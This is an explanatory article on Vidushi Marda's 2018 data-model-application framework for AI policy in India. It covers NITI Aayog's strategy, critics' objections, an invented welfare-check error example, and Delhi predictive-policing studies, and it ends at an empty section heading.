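# Vidushi Marda's 2018 framework for AI policy in India and the limits of data-driven decisions

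## India's plans for AI in 2018 and what Marda objected to

"Artificial intelligence policy in India" is a 2018 article by the Indian lawyer Vidushi Marda in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*. Marda argues that governments should take account of the technical limits of AI systems while making policy, and that the social and ethical problems arising from those limits should help determine the policy's goals. The article offers a framework for discussing these limits at three stages of a system (data, model and application) and applies it to problems in several Indian sectors.

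In 2018 Marda was a programme officer at ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for free expression, where she worked on how machine learning affects human rights. According to Carnegie India's profile *Vidushi Marda*, she studied law at Christ University, and India's Supreme Court cited her work in its ruling on the right to privacy. She was the primary author of ARTICLE 19's report on AI, privacy and free expression, which she discussed in a *Forum Q&A* interview with Dean Jackson. A profile by the research institute Data & Society, *Vidushi Marda*, describes her as an independent lawyer and co-executive director of REAL ML, a nonprofit that turns research on algorithmic accountability into practical interventions.

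The article appeared in a theme issue on governing AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to the issue, Corinne Cath writes that its eight articles came out of three workshops that the editors held in 2017 and 2018 at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The workshops covered the ethical auditing of automated decisions, responsibility and governance, and explainable algorithms. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the issue, *Governing artificial intelligence* (2018), misprints the journal as series B instead of series A, which covers mathematics, physics and engineering.

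### Machine learning and data-driven decisions

Machine learning means building software that finds patterns in past examples and uses them to classify or predict new cases. In its most common form, people collect examples whose outcomes they already know, and a program searches for connections between the details of those examples and their outcomes. Once the program is accurate enough, its makers apply it to cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A data-driven decision is one that a person or a machine bases on patterns that software found in recorded data.

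The *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper released in June 2018 by the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, gives an example from schools in Andhra Pradesh, a state in the south-east. To reduce drop-outs, the state government worked with Microsoft to run the records of all its pupils through a machine learning application. The application used details such as gender, family circumstances, marks, the condition of the school and the skills of the teachers. It identified about 19,500 pupils in the government schools of one district, Visakhapatnam, as likely to drop out in the 2018–19 school year. District officials could then offer counselling to those children and their parents.

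NITI Aayog reported how many pupils were flagged but gave no error rate, so readers cannot tell how many of the 19,500 would have stayed in school anyway, or how many of the children who left were never flagged. A wrong prediction here may lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary counselling session. The same method can also guide police patrols or decisions about who receives benefits, where a mistake does much more harm to the person affected.

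Marda (2020) later wrote that AI had moved into daily life so quickly because computing power and data were more plentiful than ever, and because governments and industry were drawn to the large-scale prediction and classification this made possible. In India, the government itself was creating much of the data.

### The government's plans

The background to India's AI plans included two national programmes, Digital India and Make in India. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, describes the first as an effort to build universal digital infrastructure and the second as a push for domestic production, which in AI means computer hardware. A third programme, the Smart Cities Mission, covered 99 cities with an expected investment of 2.04 trillion rupees. Its plans included smart meters for water and electricity, digital public services, and better public safety through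 city design and "surveillance analytics". NITI Aayog considered such cities especially suitable for AI because they generate large amounts of data.

The first paper devoted to AI came from a Task Force that the Ministry of Commerce and Industry set up in August 2017. Its chairman, V. Kamakoti (2018), in *Accelerating India's Economic Transformation*, summed up its mission by asking how India could use AI for economic benefit and what the right policy and legal framework would be. The report came out in March 2018 and covered ten domains, including manufacturing, health, agriculture, education, national security and technology for disabled people. The members asked for a National Artificial Intelligence Mission with 12 billion rupees over five years, as well as data banks and exchanges with an ombudsman. They expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, but called for studies specific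 to India. They saw AI as a source of growth and also as a "scalable problem solver", a phrase quoted in Digital Watch's *India*.

The Task Force addressed ethics, and R. Shashank Reddy (2018), in *India Takes the First Step to Building an AI Vision*, praised its members for taking on the difficult questions. They wanted explainable AI systems and rigorous audits of data sets to prevent bias. They also held that data protection should be improved before data sharing was encouraged. Reddy's main reservations were that the Task Force covered national security too thinly and that NITI Aayog might duplicate its work.

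Kamakoti's slides also include a proposal to detect crowds from mobile phone records. Telecom operators would report the number of connections at each of about 6,000 towers every ten minutes. Software would learn how many connections to expect under different conditions, such as festivals or rain, and mark a potential event on the city map when a tower's count was well above its average. The slides describe the data feed, averages and maps in some detail, but not who would receive the alerts or what those people would be entitled to do about them.

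The finance minister had asked for a national programme in the 2018 budget speech, and NITI Aayog's *National Strategy* followed in June under the slogan #AIforAll. It concentrated on healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. NITI Aayog chose these five because it judged that private companies alone would not deliver the results society needed. Agriculture, for instance, ranked low in estimates of AI's commercial value but employed 49% of the workforce.

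The case for AI in these sectors rested on real shortages. By NITI Aayog's figures, India had 0.76 doctors per 1,000 people, below the World Health Organization's recommended one, and 1.3 hospital beds per 1,000, below a recommended 3.5. More than a million people developed cancer each year, but the country had barely 2,000 pathologists experienced in the disease. Patients from four northern and eastern states who went to Tata Memorial Hospital in Mumbai travelled over 1,800 kilometres on average. Software that helped general pathologists diagnose cancer accurately could make some of that expertise available closer to where patients live. NITI Aayog was already preparing a pilot with Microsoft and Forus Health in which a portable device would screen for diabetic eye disease at rural camps with little or no internet connection.

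Education suffered partly from a poor distribution of teachers. Uttar Pradesh had 174,000 vacancies for elementary teachers, while other parts of the state had a surplus of 66,000 teachers. NITI Aayog proposed software to match postings to need, and teaching programs that adjust to each child in classrooms where one teacher handles several grades at once. It also cited a text-message service that told farmers when to sow. The service reached more than 3,000 farmers in 2017, with reported yield gains of 10% to 30%.

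NITI Aayog also wanted India to become a "garage" for emerging and developing economies, where companies could build and refine AI products that would then suit other countries with similar problems. For example, a tool for the early diagnosis of tuberculosis that worked in India could then be used in South East Asia or Africa. The paper put the potential market at 40% of the world's people and called India an ideal "test-bed".

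The chapter on ethics, privacy and security comes near the end. In it, NITI Aayog rejected the common belief among developers that algorithms are neutral, arguing that existing data may carry biases that have been reinforced over time. It also noted that human officials and judges are biased, and that an algorithm that weighs more factors might discriminate less than they do, but it still wanted AI tools to meet much higher standards. To address bias, it suggested identifying the biases built into a system, assessing their impact and then reducing them, a "reactive approach" that it said might serve until better techniques arrived. It recommended a data protection law, privacy rules for particular sectors, and ethics councils at the new research centres. On liability, it favoured a negligence test, with legal protection for developers who had taken proper care, and would have barred lawsuits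 over purely speculative harm.

The law that NITI Aayog recommended did not yet exist. The Supreme Court had recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, and a committee under Justice Srikrishna was working on a bill. But according to *Artificial intelligence in neurology, ethics, recent guideline, and law*, an article on AI in Indian medicine, the Information Technology Act 2000 was India's only data protection statute until 2023. Under that act, companies handling data were liable to pay compensation. In 2018, ministries were planning to pool and analyse personal records across whole sectors without a general law on how anyone could use them.

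### What critics said at the time

The most detailed criticism came from the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, which published responses to both papers in June 2018. In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues welcomed the National Strategy and found its treatment of ethics broader than the Task Force's, but objected that NITI Aayog had named problems without providing the means to deal with them. NITI Aayog accepted that AI can amplify bias but proposed little to address biased historical data in India. It also omitted obvious regulatory tools, such as discrimination impact assessments, certification, and investigations by a privacy regulator. On privacy, it did not discuss redress, a right to have an automated decision explained, or a right to opt out of one.

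Abraham and colleagues most sharply criticised two of the strategy's proposals, the first of which was surveillance. In the chapter on smart cities, NITI Aayog recommended command centres that track people's movements, and software that scans social media to predict activities that might disturb the peace. The critics thought this incompatible with due process and with the rule that police need reasonable suspicion of a particular person. As evidence that such systems work, NITI Aayog had reported a 27% fall in crime in Surat after AI-powered safety systems were installed. It gave no dates and no comparison with other cities, so readers cannot tell from the figure whether the systems caused the fall.

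Marda also objected to the plan to make India a "garage", or test-bed, for AI. She argued that a country without a comprehensive privacy law should not seek leadership in AI by testing technologies with unknown effects on its own people. This objection is stronger than it may look, because test-beds attract foreign companies partly by letting them experiment freely, and India had few rules in 2018 to limit that freedom.

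In *The AI Task Force Report*, Hickok, Mohandas and Barooah (2018) criticized the Task Force's earlier paper for recommending audits against bias without discussing how AI might worsen discrimination by caste or gender. The Centre for Internet and Society also thought the Task Force held government to no higher standard than private business, though a state has more power over citizens and a duty to protect their rights. The Task Force treated Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, as a ready source of reliable data while the Supreme Court was still deciding whether the system was constitutional.

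The Centre objected that both papers were released quietly and without a call for public comments. The government had been a little more open than this suggests. Kamakoti listed a website through which the Task Force had sought public input, and NITI Aayog labelled its strategy a discussion paper, leaving out costs and details of execution until after wider consultation.

Urvashi Aneja (2019), in *The Problem With India’s ‘AI for All’ Strategy*, doubted that the data could support the plans at all. Women made up less than 30% of India's internet users, and only 14% of rural women owned a mobile phone. Systems that learn from digital records would therefore have little data on a large part of the population, and a scheme like Kamakoti's, which counts phones, misses anyone without one. Aneja did not expect more internet access alone to solve this, since most Indians find work and health care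 through informal channels that leave no record. Aneja's example from medicine was IBM's Watson, which one Indian hospital group had adopted to help with cancer care. Physicians warned of a strong risk of misdiagnosis because Watson had been trained on data from American patients.

### Marda's objection

Much of this criticism concerns what the two papers left out, but Marda's concerns timing. Marda writes that in India and several other jurisdictions, the limits and risks of data-driven decisions "still feature as retrospective considerations", meaning that people consider them after planning or building a system. NITI Aayog had described its own approach to bias in similar terms, calling it reactive.

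The order matters because a department that hasn't yet committed to a system can check whether its records are good enough to support a prediction, and drop the idea if they are not. Once it has bought the software and trained its staff, it will tend to look for ways to adjust the system, and it becomes much harder to ask whether to have the system at all.

Marda's criticism does not entirely fit the National Strategy. NITI Aayog wanted developers to assess possible harm from the start and at every stage of building a model, though it left this to self-regulation. The strategy does much less to address the other half of Marda's argument, that known risks should shape the aims of policy. NITI Aayog chose sectors and uses of AI for their potential benefits and discussed the risks in a separate chapter. The proposals to track movement and scan social media appear on page 40, while the ethics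 chapter begins on page 85 and contains no specific limits on either proposal.

Marda's second complaint, in Cath's summary, was that the Indian debate centred on innovation, growth and the concerns of government and industry, at the expense of social and ethical questions. Marda wanted civil society groups to have an equal role when governments draw up rules for AI, since these groups are often closest to the people the systems affect. Cath edited the issue and shared that concern, so the summary is sympathetic.

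This is somewhat too broad as a description of goals. NITI Aayog wrote that social good should guide India's approach ahead of revenue growth, and Marda acknowledges in her abstract that Indian policy aimed at "economic growth and social good". The point about participation is easier to document. Eleven of the Task Force's 18 members came from AI research and industry, two were women, and the Centre for Internet and Society noted that none came from civil society. NITI Aayog thanked Nvidia, Intel, IBM, McKinsey, Accenture, the software industry's trade association and several researchers for their help with the National Strategy, and gave Accenture special credit for helping produce it. It thanked no organisation representing patients, farmers, pupils or residents of the smart cities.

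## How the framework works: data, model and application

Marda's framework is based on the argument that the technical limits of machine learning systems cause social and ethical problems. Policymakers should therefore take these problems into account when setting the aims of policy, before anyone puts a system into use.

*Astra* (2026), a guide to assessing AI risk in India, contrasts machine learning with older kinds of engineering. An engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear, but machine learning systems generally have no comparable guarantee about their errors. Developers usually test them on data similar to their training data, and the results often don't hold when conditions change. Officials may know little about these limits. People interviewed for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) described decision-makers who had great confidence in high-tech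 solutions but little involvement in technology policy. One of them, a policy researcher, complained that mission statements for public sector AI portrayed it "like magic".

At the third step, a department that learns its software makes mistakes will normally try to reduce them, but Marda thinks the mistakes can also be a reason to change the goal. For example, a welfare department that sets out to remove ineligible households from its lists might discover that its records are poor and decide instead to look for eligible households that receive nothing.

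This step also assumes that fixing a harmful system later is worse than questioning it first. That is plausible for food or pensions, since a later software update doesn't help a family that has already gone hungry for three months. It is less plausible where mistakes do little harm, as with the drop-out predictions in Andhra Pradesh, where it could be sensible to try the system and correct it.

In the *Introduction* (2019) to GISWatch's collection of reports on AI and human rights, Marda set out some of the questions officials should ask, including who defines the problem that a system will solve, whom the data represents, and who designs and oversees the training. She cited the 2018 article for the view that studying only a system's deployment is not enough to understand its effects.

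### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. A state department uses software to check 10,000 households that receive a benefit, 2% of which are ineligible. The software flags 90% of the ineligible households. It also produces false positives, which are eligible households that it wrongly flags. Of the 10,000 households, 2,000 have poor records and 8,000 have good ones. The software wrongly flags 10% of the eligible households with poor records and 5% of those with good records.

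| | Poor records | Good records | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Ineligible | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Ineligible and flagged | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| Eligible | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
| Eligible but flagged | 196 | 392 | 588 |
| All flags | 232 | 536 | 768 |

Of the 768 flags, 588 (77%) are wrong, because ineligible households are rare. Even a low error rate produces many wrong flags among 9,800 eligible households, and there are only 200 ineligible ones to find. Households with poor records are a fifth of the total but receive a third of the wrong flags.

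The software classifies 9,392 of the 10,000 households correctly, so a supplier could still advertise it as 94% accurate, even though software that flagged no households would be 98% accurate.

### The data stage

The data stage covers how people choose, record and label the examples that a system learns from. Baas points out in *AI and Bias* that datasets reflect the history of those choices. Some people may also be missing from the data altogether.

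Marda applied this stage to a project in the western city of Pune, which announced in 2017 that it would become the world's first "smart sanitation city". Malavika Prasad and Marda studied the plans in GISWatch's *Interrogating “smartness”* (2019). Sensors would count the users of public toilets, detect pathogens and measure the flow through treatment plants. A control centre would use the readings to schedule cleaning and maintenance, and the city was considering using AI to analyse the data.

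Most of the cleaners are Dalit women, from communities that the caste system treats as untouchable, and many work through contractors without the full protection of labour law. No sensor recorded their workload, the hazards they faced or whether they had protective equipment. Prasad and Marda also found no evidence that these workers had attended the public meetings about the project, at least two of which took place in housing societies. They concluded that any AI system built on this data would not account for the workers' needs. This was a forecast, based on public documents and interviews, because the AI was still only a plan.

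Even when people appear in the data, their labels may be wrong. In 2019, Marda gave the example of software that uses data on past crime to direct police to particular places. Its developers treat police records as the truth about crime, although people report some offences more than others and police watch some groups more closely.

The welfare check could have the same problem. If its developers used officials' past decisions as labels, and officials used to cancel the benefit of anyone who was out when they visited, the software would learn to associate absence with ineligibility. If the developers then tested it against the old decisions, they would count each repeated mistake as correct. The department would discover the 588 wrong flags only if somebody independently checked a sample of households.

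If the department improved the poor records enough to cut the false positive rate for those households from 10% to 5%, wrong flags would fall from 588 to 490, and those households, a fifth of the total, would receive only a fifth of them. But 73% of all flags would still be wrong, because ineligible households would be just as rare.

A department has to examine groups separately to find such differences. The Government of India's e-governance division recommends testing models on rural and urban data and auditing them for regional bias. In the welfare example, an average false positive rate of 6% would hide that one group's rate is double the other's.

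### The model stage

At the model stage, developers decide what the system will predict, train it, and choose which errors to avoid. Deciding what to predict can be difficult because developers cannot measure eligibility directly. They need a substitute they can measure, such as a past cancellation or an income above the legal limit. A household with an irregular income might fail one of these tests and pass the other.

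The result is new information about the household that nobody collected from it. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), Daly, Hagendorff, Marda and colleagues criticised India's draft data protection bill of the time for dealing inadequately with such inferred data. It is much harder to disprove a prediction than a recorded date of birth, which a person can show is wrong by producing a certificate.

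Most systems of this kind give each case a score and flag those above a cut-off. Suppose the department raises the cut-off, so that both false positive rates halve but the software catches only 70% of ineligible households. The number of eligible households wrongly flagged falls from 588 to 294, while the number of ineligible households that keep the benefit rises from 20 to 60. Whether this is better depends on how much harm a wrong flag does and how much money the missed cases cost. Developers can calculate the results of each cut-off, but choosing one is a policy decision, which a contractor will make if ministers do not.

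Fairness between groups creates a further conflict. *Astra* notes that equal outcomes across groups are mathematically impossible unless the data meet special conditions that are often out of reach. For instance, suppose the example covered two districts, with 2% of households ineligible in one and 4% in the other, and the software had a 90% catch rate and a 5% false positive rate in both. A flag would then be correct 27% of the time in the first district and 43% in the second. If the department adjusted the software until flags were equally reliable in both districts, at least one of the error rates would differ between them. Someone must therefore decide which kind of equality matters most for this benefit.

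It may also be hard to explain why the software flagged a household. Cath describes two approaches to complex systems: explaining an individual decision to the person affected, and auditing the system by comparing its inputs with its outputs. An audit could reveal the higher error rate for poorly recorded households even if nobody understood how the software worked. It would do little for a family that needs to know, for example, that its ration card and land record spell a name differently. Kroll, whose article appeared in the same theme issue as Marda's, rejects the idea that software can be too complicated to control and considers it malpractice for an organisation to use an inadequate system.

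Outside scrutiny of AI is harder in India than in the West, where, according to *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, journalists, campaigners and lawmakers know more about AI and can access data and software interfaces. One of the paper's interviewees called the opacity in India "quite acute".

### The application stage

The application stage covers where an organisation uses the system, on whom, and what happens as a result of its output. This stage matters most in the welfare example. If a flag stops payment automatically, 588 eligible households lose their benefit. If the flag instead prompts an official to visit while payments continue, those households lose money only if the official also makes a mistake.

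The software is quite good for deciding which households to visit. An official who visited households at random would find one ineligible household in every 50, compared with roughly one in four among flagged households. The predictions could save inspectors a great deal of time, but they are far too unreliable to justify stopping payment.

Visits also have drawbacks. Households with poor records would receive more than their share, and the department would need enough staff for 768 visits. If it could manage only 300, its managers might be tempted to let the remaining flags take effect without a visit, which would change the policy without any announcement.

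The consultancy MicroSave recommends a similar distinction, treating dashboards and basic predictions as low-stakes, and decisions about ration eligibility, crop losses or school places as high-stakes. When a model leads an office to stop a pension, MicroSave wants the pensioner to receive a clear explanation and a simple way to appeal to a human, with both built in from the design stage.

Appeals help only the households that manage to use them. If half of the 588 households appealed successfully, the other 294 would still go without a benefit they were entitled to. Households with poor records would probably do worst, because the missing or inconsistent papers that led to the flag are the ones they would need to win an appeal.

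India's general data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, gives people rights over their data but no right to contest an automated classification as such, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Act does require data to be accurate and complete when someone uses it to make a decision affecting a person. That could help a family whose name is misspelt, but not one that the software has flagged even though all its records are correct.

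### Objections to the framework

One objection is that technical limits change. Machine learning is far more capable than in 2018, and a policy built around the weaknesses of that year's software would now be badly out of date. Better software might, for example, match misspelt names across databases and so remove much of the disadvantage that households with poor records face. A government that rejected a system in 2018 would have good reason to reconsider it.

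Officials can reuse the framework whenever the technology changes because it directs them to the places where limits arise. Some of these limits also have little to do with software quality. If the welfare system's false positive rates halved and it still caught all 180 cases, 62% of its flags would be wrong. The overall false positive rate would have to fall from 6% to below about 1.8% before most flags were right. Better software also cannot reveal the needs of Pune's sanitation workers if nobody records those needs.

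The Pune case also shows that greater accuracy can make a system more harmful. Prasad and Marda feared that the sensors would put cleaners under surveillance around the clock, and better sensors would make that surveillance more complete. They advised critics to question a system's existence and purpose as well as its accuracy. Objections to its existence or purpose, unlike those based only on errors, will not weaken as errors become rarer.

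Defenders of automation can also reply that human officials make mistakes, a serious point that NITI Aayog made in the National Strategy. Someone who looked only at the software's faults could reject an improvement. If officials in the invented department had wrongly cancelled benefits for 8% of eligible households, they would have harmed 784 households, compared with 588 for software that stopped payments automatically.

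Officials should make this comparison at the model stage, before they buy anything, and it should cover more than the total number of errors. The department would need to know whether its officials also made twice as many mistakes with poorly recorded households, and how easily people could get a mistake reversed. A family can argue with an official at the door. A fault in the software also affects every district that uses it, while a careless official affects one area. The comparison might still favour the software, particularly if it only prompts visits.

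A more theoretical difficulty is that the three stages overlap. In the welfare example, visits would produce new records only about the 768 flagged households, not the other 9,232, which include the 20 ineligible households the software missed. If developers trained the next version on those records, decisions made at the application stage would determine what data it learned from. The stages also overlap in the Pune study. Prasad and Marda treat the absence of the workers as a problem with data, but it also follows from the model-stage decision to make efficient maintenance the goal. They acknowledge the connection when they write that choices about data help define a system's goals and measures of success.

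This matters less if the stages are a way of organising questions. Record keepers know who is missing from the files, developers know how they set the cut-off, and front-line staff know what happens after the system flags a case. Dividing the questions by stage helps a ministry find the right person to ask. The division becomes dangerous only if the ministry also divides responsibility by stage, because then nobody may be checking how mistakes made by one version of the system enter the data for the next.

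The most serious objection to the framework is that it gives nobody the power to reject a system. A ministry could answer every question honestly, learn that 77% of its flags are wrong, and still stop the payments. Marda's abstract offers a way to deliberate, but it doesn't name an institution that could reject a system or a level of error that should lead to rejection.

Marda gave a partial answer in 2019, when she called for human rights impact assessments before deployment, including a check on whether a system is legal. ARTICLE 19, her employer at the time, similarly recommended in *Governance with teeth* (2019) relying on human rights law and the bodies that enforce it, informed by the technical limits of AI. Forum of Federations' *Government with Algorithms* (2025) would have India's administrators and courts set context-specific limits on the changes that AI may suggest or carry out.

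Marda gave the example of the Home Ministry's plan for a national facial recognition system in her 2020 Seminar essay, *India and global artificial intelligence governance*. Under the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy ruling, a measure that infringes privacy must pursue a legitimate aim, be rationally connected to that aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Marda argued that the plan failed this test. She pointed to evidence that the technology was unreliable, and noted that the ministry had traced the plan's legal basis to a 2009 Cabinet note, which she considered at best a procedural document.

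The same test could distinguish between the two uses of the invented welfare check, if a court accepted that combining household records infringes privacy. Saving public money for eligible families is a legitimate aim, and the flags have a rational connection to it, since flagged households are far more likely to be ineligible than households chosen at random. Stopping payment automatically would probably fail on necessity, because a visit could serve the same aim with much less harm. A court could reach that conclusion without setting a maximum error rate. But courts usually hear such cases only after somebody sues, and by then the department may have been stopping payments for months. For the test to work as Marda intended, some authority would have to apply it before the system went into use and have the power to block the system if it failed the test.

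## What studies of Indian police and welfare systems found

In 2020 Marda and the sociologist Shivangi Narayan published "Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System", a study of how the Delhi Police create the records behind their crime maps. They did fieldwork in the force's Digital Mapping Division, whose staff made hotspot maps by hand to show where the police had recorded the most crime. The Delhi Police planned to base prediction software called the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System (CMAPS) on these maps.

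Marda and Narayan had hoped to examine datasets, models and results. After spending time in the division, they realised they had to start earlier, with how staff created the data and what they took for granted, as Marda explained in Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19*. This kind of fieldwork can uncover judgements that the dataset does not record, but it cannot measure how often they change an entry. That would require comparing recordings of calls with the entries staff made.

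Narayan (2017), in *What ails smart policing in India?*, gave three reasons why CMAPS was not using the national police database, the obvious source of data. The connection between the two systems was incomplete, the database held only formal complaints, and its entries had no map coordinates. At the one police station Narayan studied, officers still wrote their reports on paper and constables typed them in afterwards. The mapping staff therefore relied on calls to the emergency number, 100, as well as on formal complaints. Later accounts differ on the source. Satapathy and Purohit (2022), in *Fatal prediction*, describe CMAPS as built on complaints from the national database.

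### From an emergency call to the map

Marda and Narayan found that staff answering calls to 100, the police emergency number, took calls from poorer areas less seriously than calls from affluent ones. When a call concerned a crime against a woman, they often judged whether she was at "fault", for example because she was out with a male friend or because of her clothes. In The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*, Narayan recounts call takers saying that people in poor areas were always fighting with each other and that women reported harassment mainly to teach men a lesson.

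The call taker then chooses a category. A call taker who expects quarrels from the settlement may record the harassment as a quarrel, and the mapping staff cannot tell that the caller described something else.

*Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction* (Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary, 2026) describes how the locations of street crimes in Delhi are recorded. The call taker types a description of the place, in English with some Hindi words, and may add coordinates. If not, someone has to derive them from the description. Narayan found that the call centre's location database was poor, particularly for temporary settlements without standard addresses. Calls from these settlements can easily be mapped to the wrong place.

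Meanwhile, the call taker sends the nearest patrol vehicle, whose officers judge whether a crime has taken place. If they think it has, they hand the case to the local police station, which registers a formal complaint if the victim is willing. According to police sources cited by Sriram and colleagues, fewer than 15% of calls about street crime lead to a formal complaint. Some victims don't want to spend the time, and others have left before the police arrive.

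Finally, the mapping staff decide which offences to plot. In 2017, CMAPS mapped 13 kinds of crime. The map uses the same colours and icons for rich and poor areas, and readers see only the number of incidents, not their circumstances or the earlier decisions behind the map.

In Marda's framework, most of these decisions belong to the data stage, while the choice of which crimes to map belongs to the model stage. Marda and Narayan sorted the problems into historical, representational and measurement bias. Roughly, historical bias means that records carry past prejudice forward, representational bias means that they include too much or too little about some groups, and measurement bias means that they measure something other than what the police want to know. All three could affect the harassment call.

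It is less clear whether the map understates or overstates crime in poor areas. If staff dismiss calls from these areas, the map will show too little crime there, and residents may get too little protection. But call takers also said that the "posh areas" didn't call 100 and only the poor ones did, which would make crime in poor areas look worse than it is. Both errors can occur at once, because a settlement may produce many dots for quarrels while the thefts and assaults its residents report are left off the map. Residents would then get more police attention but less help with the crimes they report.

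Even an accurate crime map may not change police officers' beliefs. A policeman told Narayan that "Muslim areas" were responsible for crime in the city. When Narayan pointed out that these areas looked free of crime on the previous days' maps, the officer replied that the residents stole elsewhere to keep the police away from their homes. Yet officers treated even a small rise in crime in such areas as proof of what they already believed. This failure occurs at the application stage, and better data would not fix it. The belief extends beyond a few officers in Delhi. Satapathy and Purohit cite a 2019 survey of 11,834 police in 21 states, in which about half said that Muslims and migrant workers were more likely to commit crimes.

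### How policing can create its own evidence

Police records depend partly on where the police are. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a neighbourhood with average crime and many immigrants. If the police watch it more closely, they will register more crime there than elsewhere, and these figures will then seem to justify the extra attention.

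In a hypothetical example of this feedback loop, two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but the police send 12 patrols to one and 8 to the other. Each patrol discovers five offences a month, so the police record 60 offences in the first neighbourhood and 40 in the second. If commanders divide the patrols in proportion to these records, the 12–8 split will continue indefinitely. If they instead move two more patrols to the apparent hotspot, the police will record 70 and 30 offences the next month, which will make the move look like a good decision.

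The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Policing in Delhi* found that police stations and cameras were unevenly spread across Delhi, which was likely to expose some sections of society to more surveillance than others.

However, the loop is weaker when the records come from victims. If residents of both neighbourhoods phoned the police about 40 offences a month regardless of the number of patrols, extra patrols would not add to these records. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) similarly treats the problem as worse for offences that officers discover themselves, such as through stop and search. Since Delhi's maps use emergency calls, they should be less vulnerable to this loop than maps based on arrests, but differences in who calls and whom the call taker believes can still skew them. SSRC's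 *Predictive Policing Is Still Racist* argues that training software on victims' reports instead of arrests does not seem to remove the bias.

An LSE blog post cites Marda and Narayan as showing that such a loop already exists in CMAPS. Marda was more careful in the interview, calling over-policing a risk. To demonstrate the loop, researchers would have to track patrols and records in the same areas over time.

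*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated policing in Baltimore in the United States. Feedback loops concentrated the simulated police in particular areas. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hotspot policing, but in most scenarios it amplified bias faster. A police force that ran a short trial might therefore choose the system that would be less fair several years later.

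### Whether the police should use prediction at all

The police have a practical reason to want forecasts, since they cannot watch every street in a large city and commanders have to decide where to send officers. India has around 140 police per 100,000 people, according to Satapathy and Purohit. In April 2019 the Delhi Police had 79,621 officers and staff, 11% below their approved strength.

Sriram and colleagues, one of whom is a retired police officer, worked with the Delhi Police on a way to predict snatching and robbery, using verified emergency calls from October 2019 to March 2021. Their model spreads a small amount of predicted risk around the place and time of each past incident, then adds these amounts together, weighting some weeks more than others. The resulting map shows where street crime is likely at each time of day in the coming week.

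The researchers found that the places most prone to street crime could change every week, although the police told them that patrol allocations stayed much the same. The police concentrated on metro stations, famous temples and busy markets. Most of these were prone to street crime, but some were not, and the police had not singled out several other places that were. This is a good argument for using data, because commanders' forecasts are often flawed, as software's can be. Street crime also suits data-based forecasting better than most offences do, since victims tend to report it almost immediately.

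However, the model learns to predict calls, and Sriram and colleagues also checked its predictions against calls. If people in some areas have given up calling the police, a model that predicts few incidents there will appear accurate.

The model's use of police expertise is riskier. Sriram and colleagues designed it to let officers add what they knew, such as a new bus stop or an offender's release from prison, because police decision-makers dislike models that ignore their knowledge. Delhi had no systematic record of such knowledge, so the researchers used simulated inputs to show how this would work. A real input might come from the policeman who blamed "Muslim areas" for crime that the map did not show, and the software would then convert his belief into a number used to assign patrols.

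Asked whether governments should ban predictive policing, Marda said that they should "abandon the idea" instead of trying to optimise it, and replace it with more thoughtful and deliberate policing. Marda's main reason was that prediction relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, while records of past crime come from a discriminatory system. The fieldwork alone does not fully support this recommendation. Marda and Narayan showed that the records are an unreliable guide to crime, but not that they are worse than the judgement of the officers who would otherwise decide. In the case of the "Muslim areas", the map was arguably less biased than the officers' judgement.

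The fact that the officer ignored the map supports Marda's position more strongly. If police accept predictions that match their beliefs and explain away the rest, software will make their prejudices look scientific without correcting them. If the police abandoned the software, commanders would still have to decide where to send patrols. Part of the answer may be to correct how officers are already distributed, which the force could do without new software. A public audit of the Delhi Police, summarised in *CAG report card finds Delhi Police lacking*, found larger staff shortages in districts with more crime, while deployment favoured districts with many VIPs.

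### Police systems in 2025 and 2026

The same audit suggests that CMAPS never became what the police had planned. In December 2015 the Delhi Police and a research institute of the Indian space agency signed an agreement to develop it, and they were due to finish in December 2018. They missed that date, and the auditors later found that the project's objectives had been abandoned and its usefulness was questionable. In 2026 SPRF's *AI Policing and Surveillance in India* still described CMAPS as guiding police deployments, but it relied on Marda and Narayan's 2020 paper for this. Sriram and colleagues wrote that the Delhi Police had not yet made full use of prediction.

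Police use of AI has nevertheless grown. SPRF reports that in March 2026 a parliamentary committee called AI a "critical enabler" of internal security. Much of the recent work concerns online crime. Software sorts complaints, searches the dark web and gives suspicion scores to bank accounts that criminals may be using to move money. False positives are still a problem, but these systems depend less on where the police patrol.

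The Safe City Project, which began in eight large cities in 2018 to protect women and children, now uses software that analyses camera footage and raises an alert when it detects supposedly suspicious movements. According to SFLC.in's *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, most of these alerts are false positives. They overwhelm understaffed control rooms and delay help for people in real danger. In serious cases, including abduction and sexual violence, the cameras raised no useful alert, and police could only consult the footage afterwards.

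During the Rath Yatra festival in Odisha, an AI-enabled police control centre failed to detect a stampede that killed three people. Investigators found that only 123 of the centre's 275 cameras were working. Outsiders rarely learn such details before something goes wrong, because authorities often refuse information requests on commercial grounds or under broad exemptions, according to SFLC.in. Researchers therefore cannot check the training data or accuracy of most police software in India.

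### Why a fairer model may not be enough

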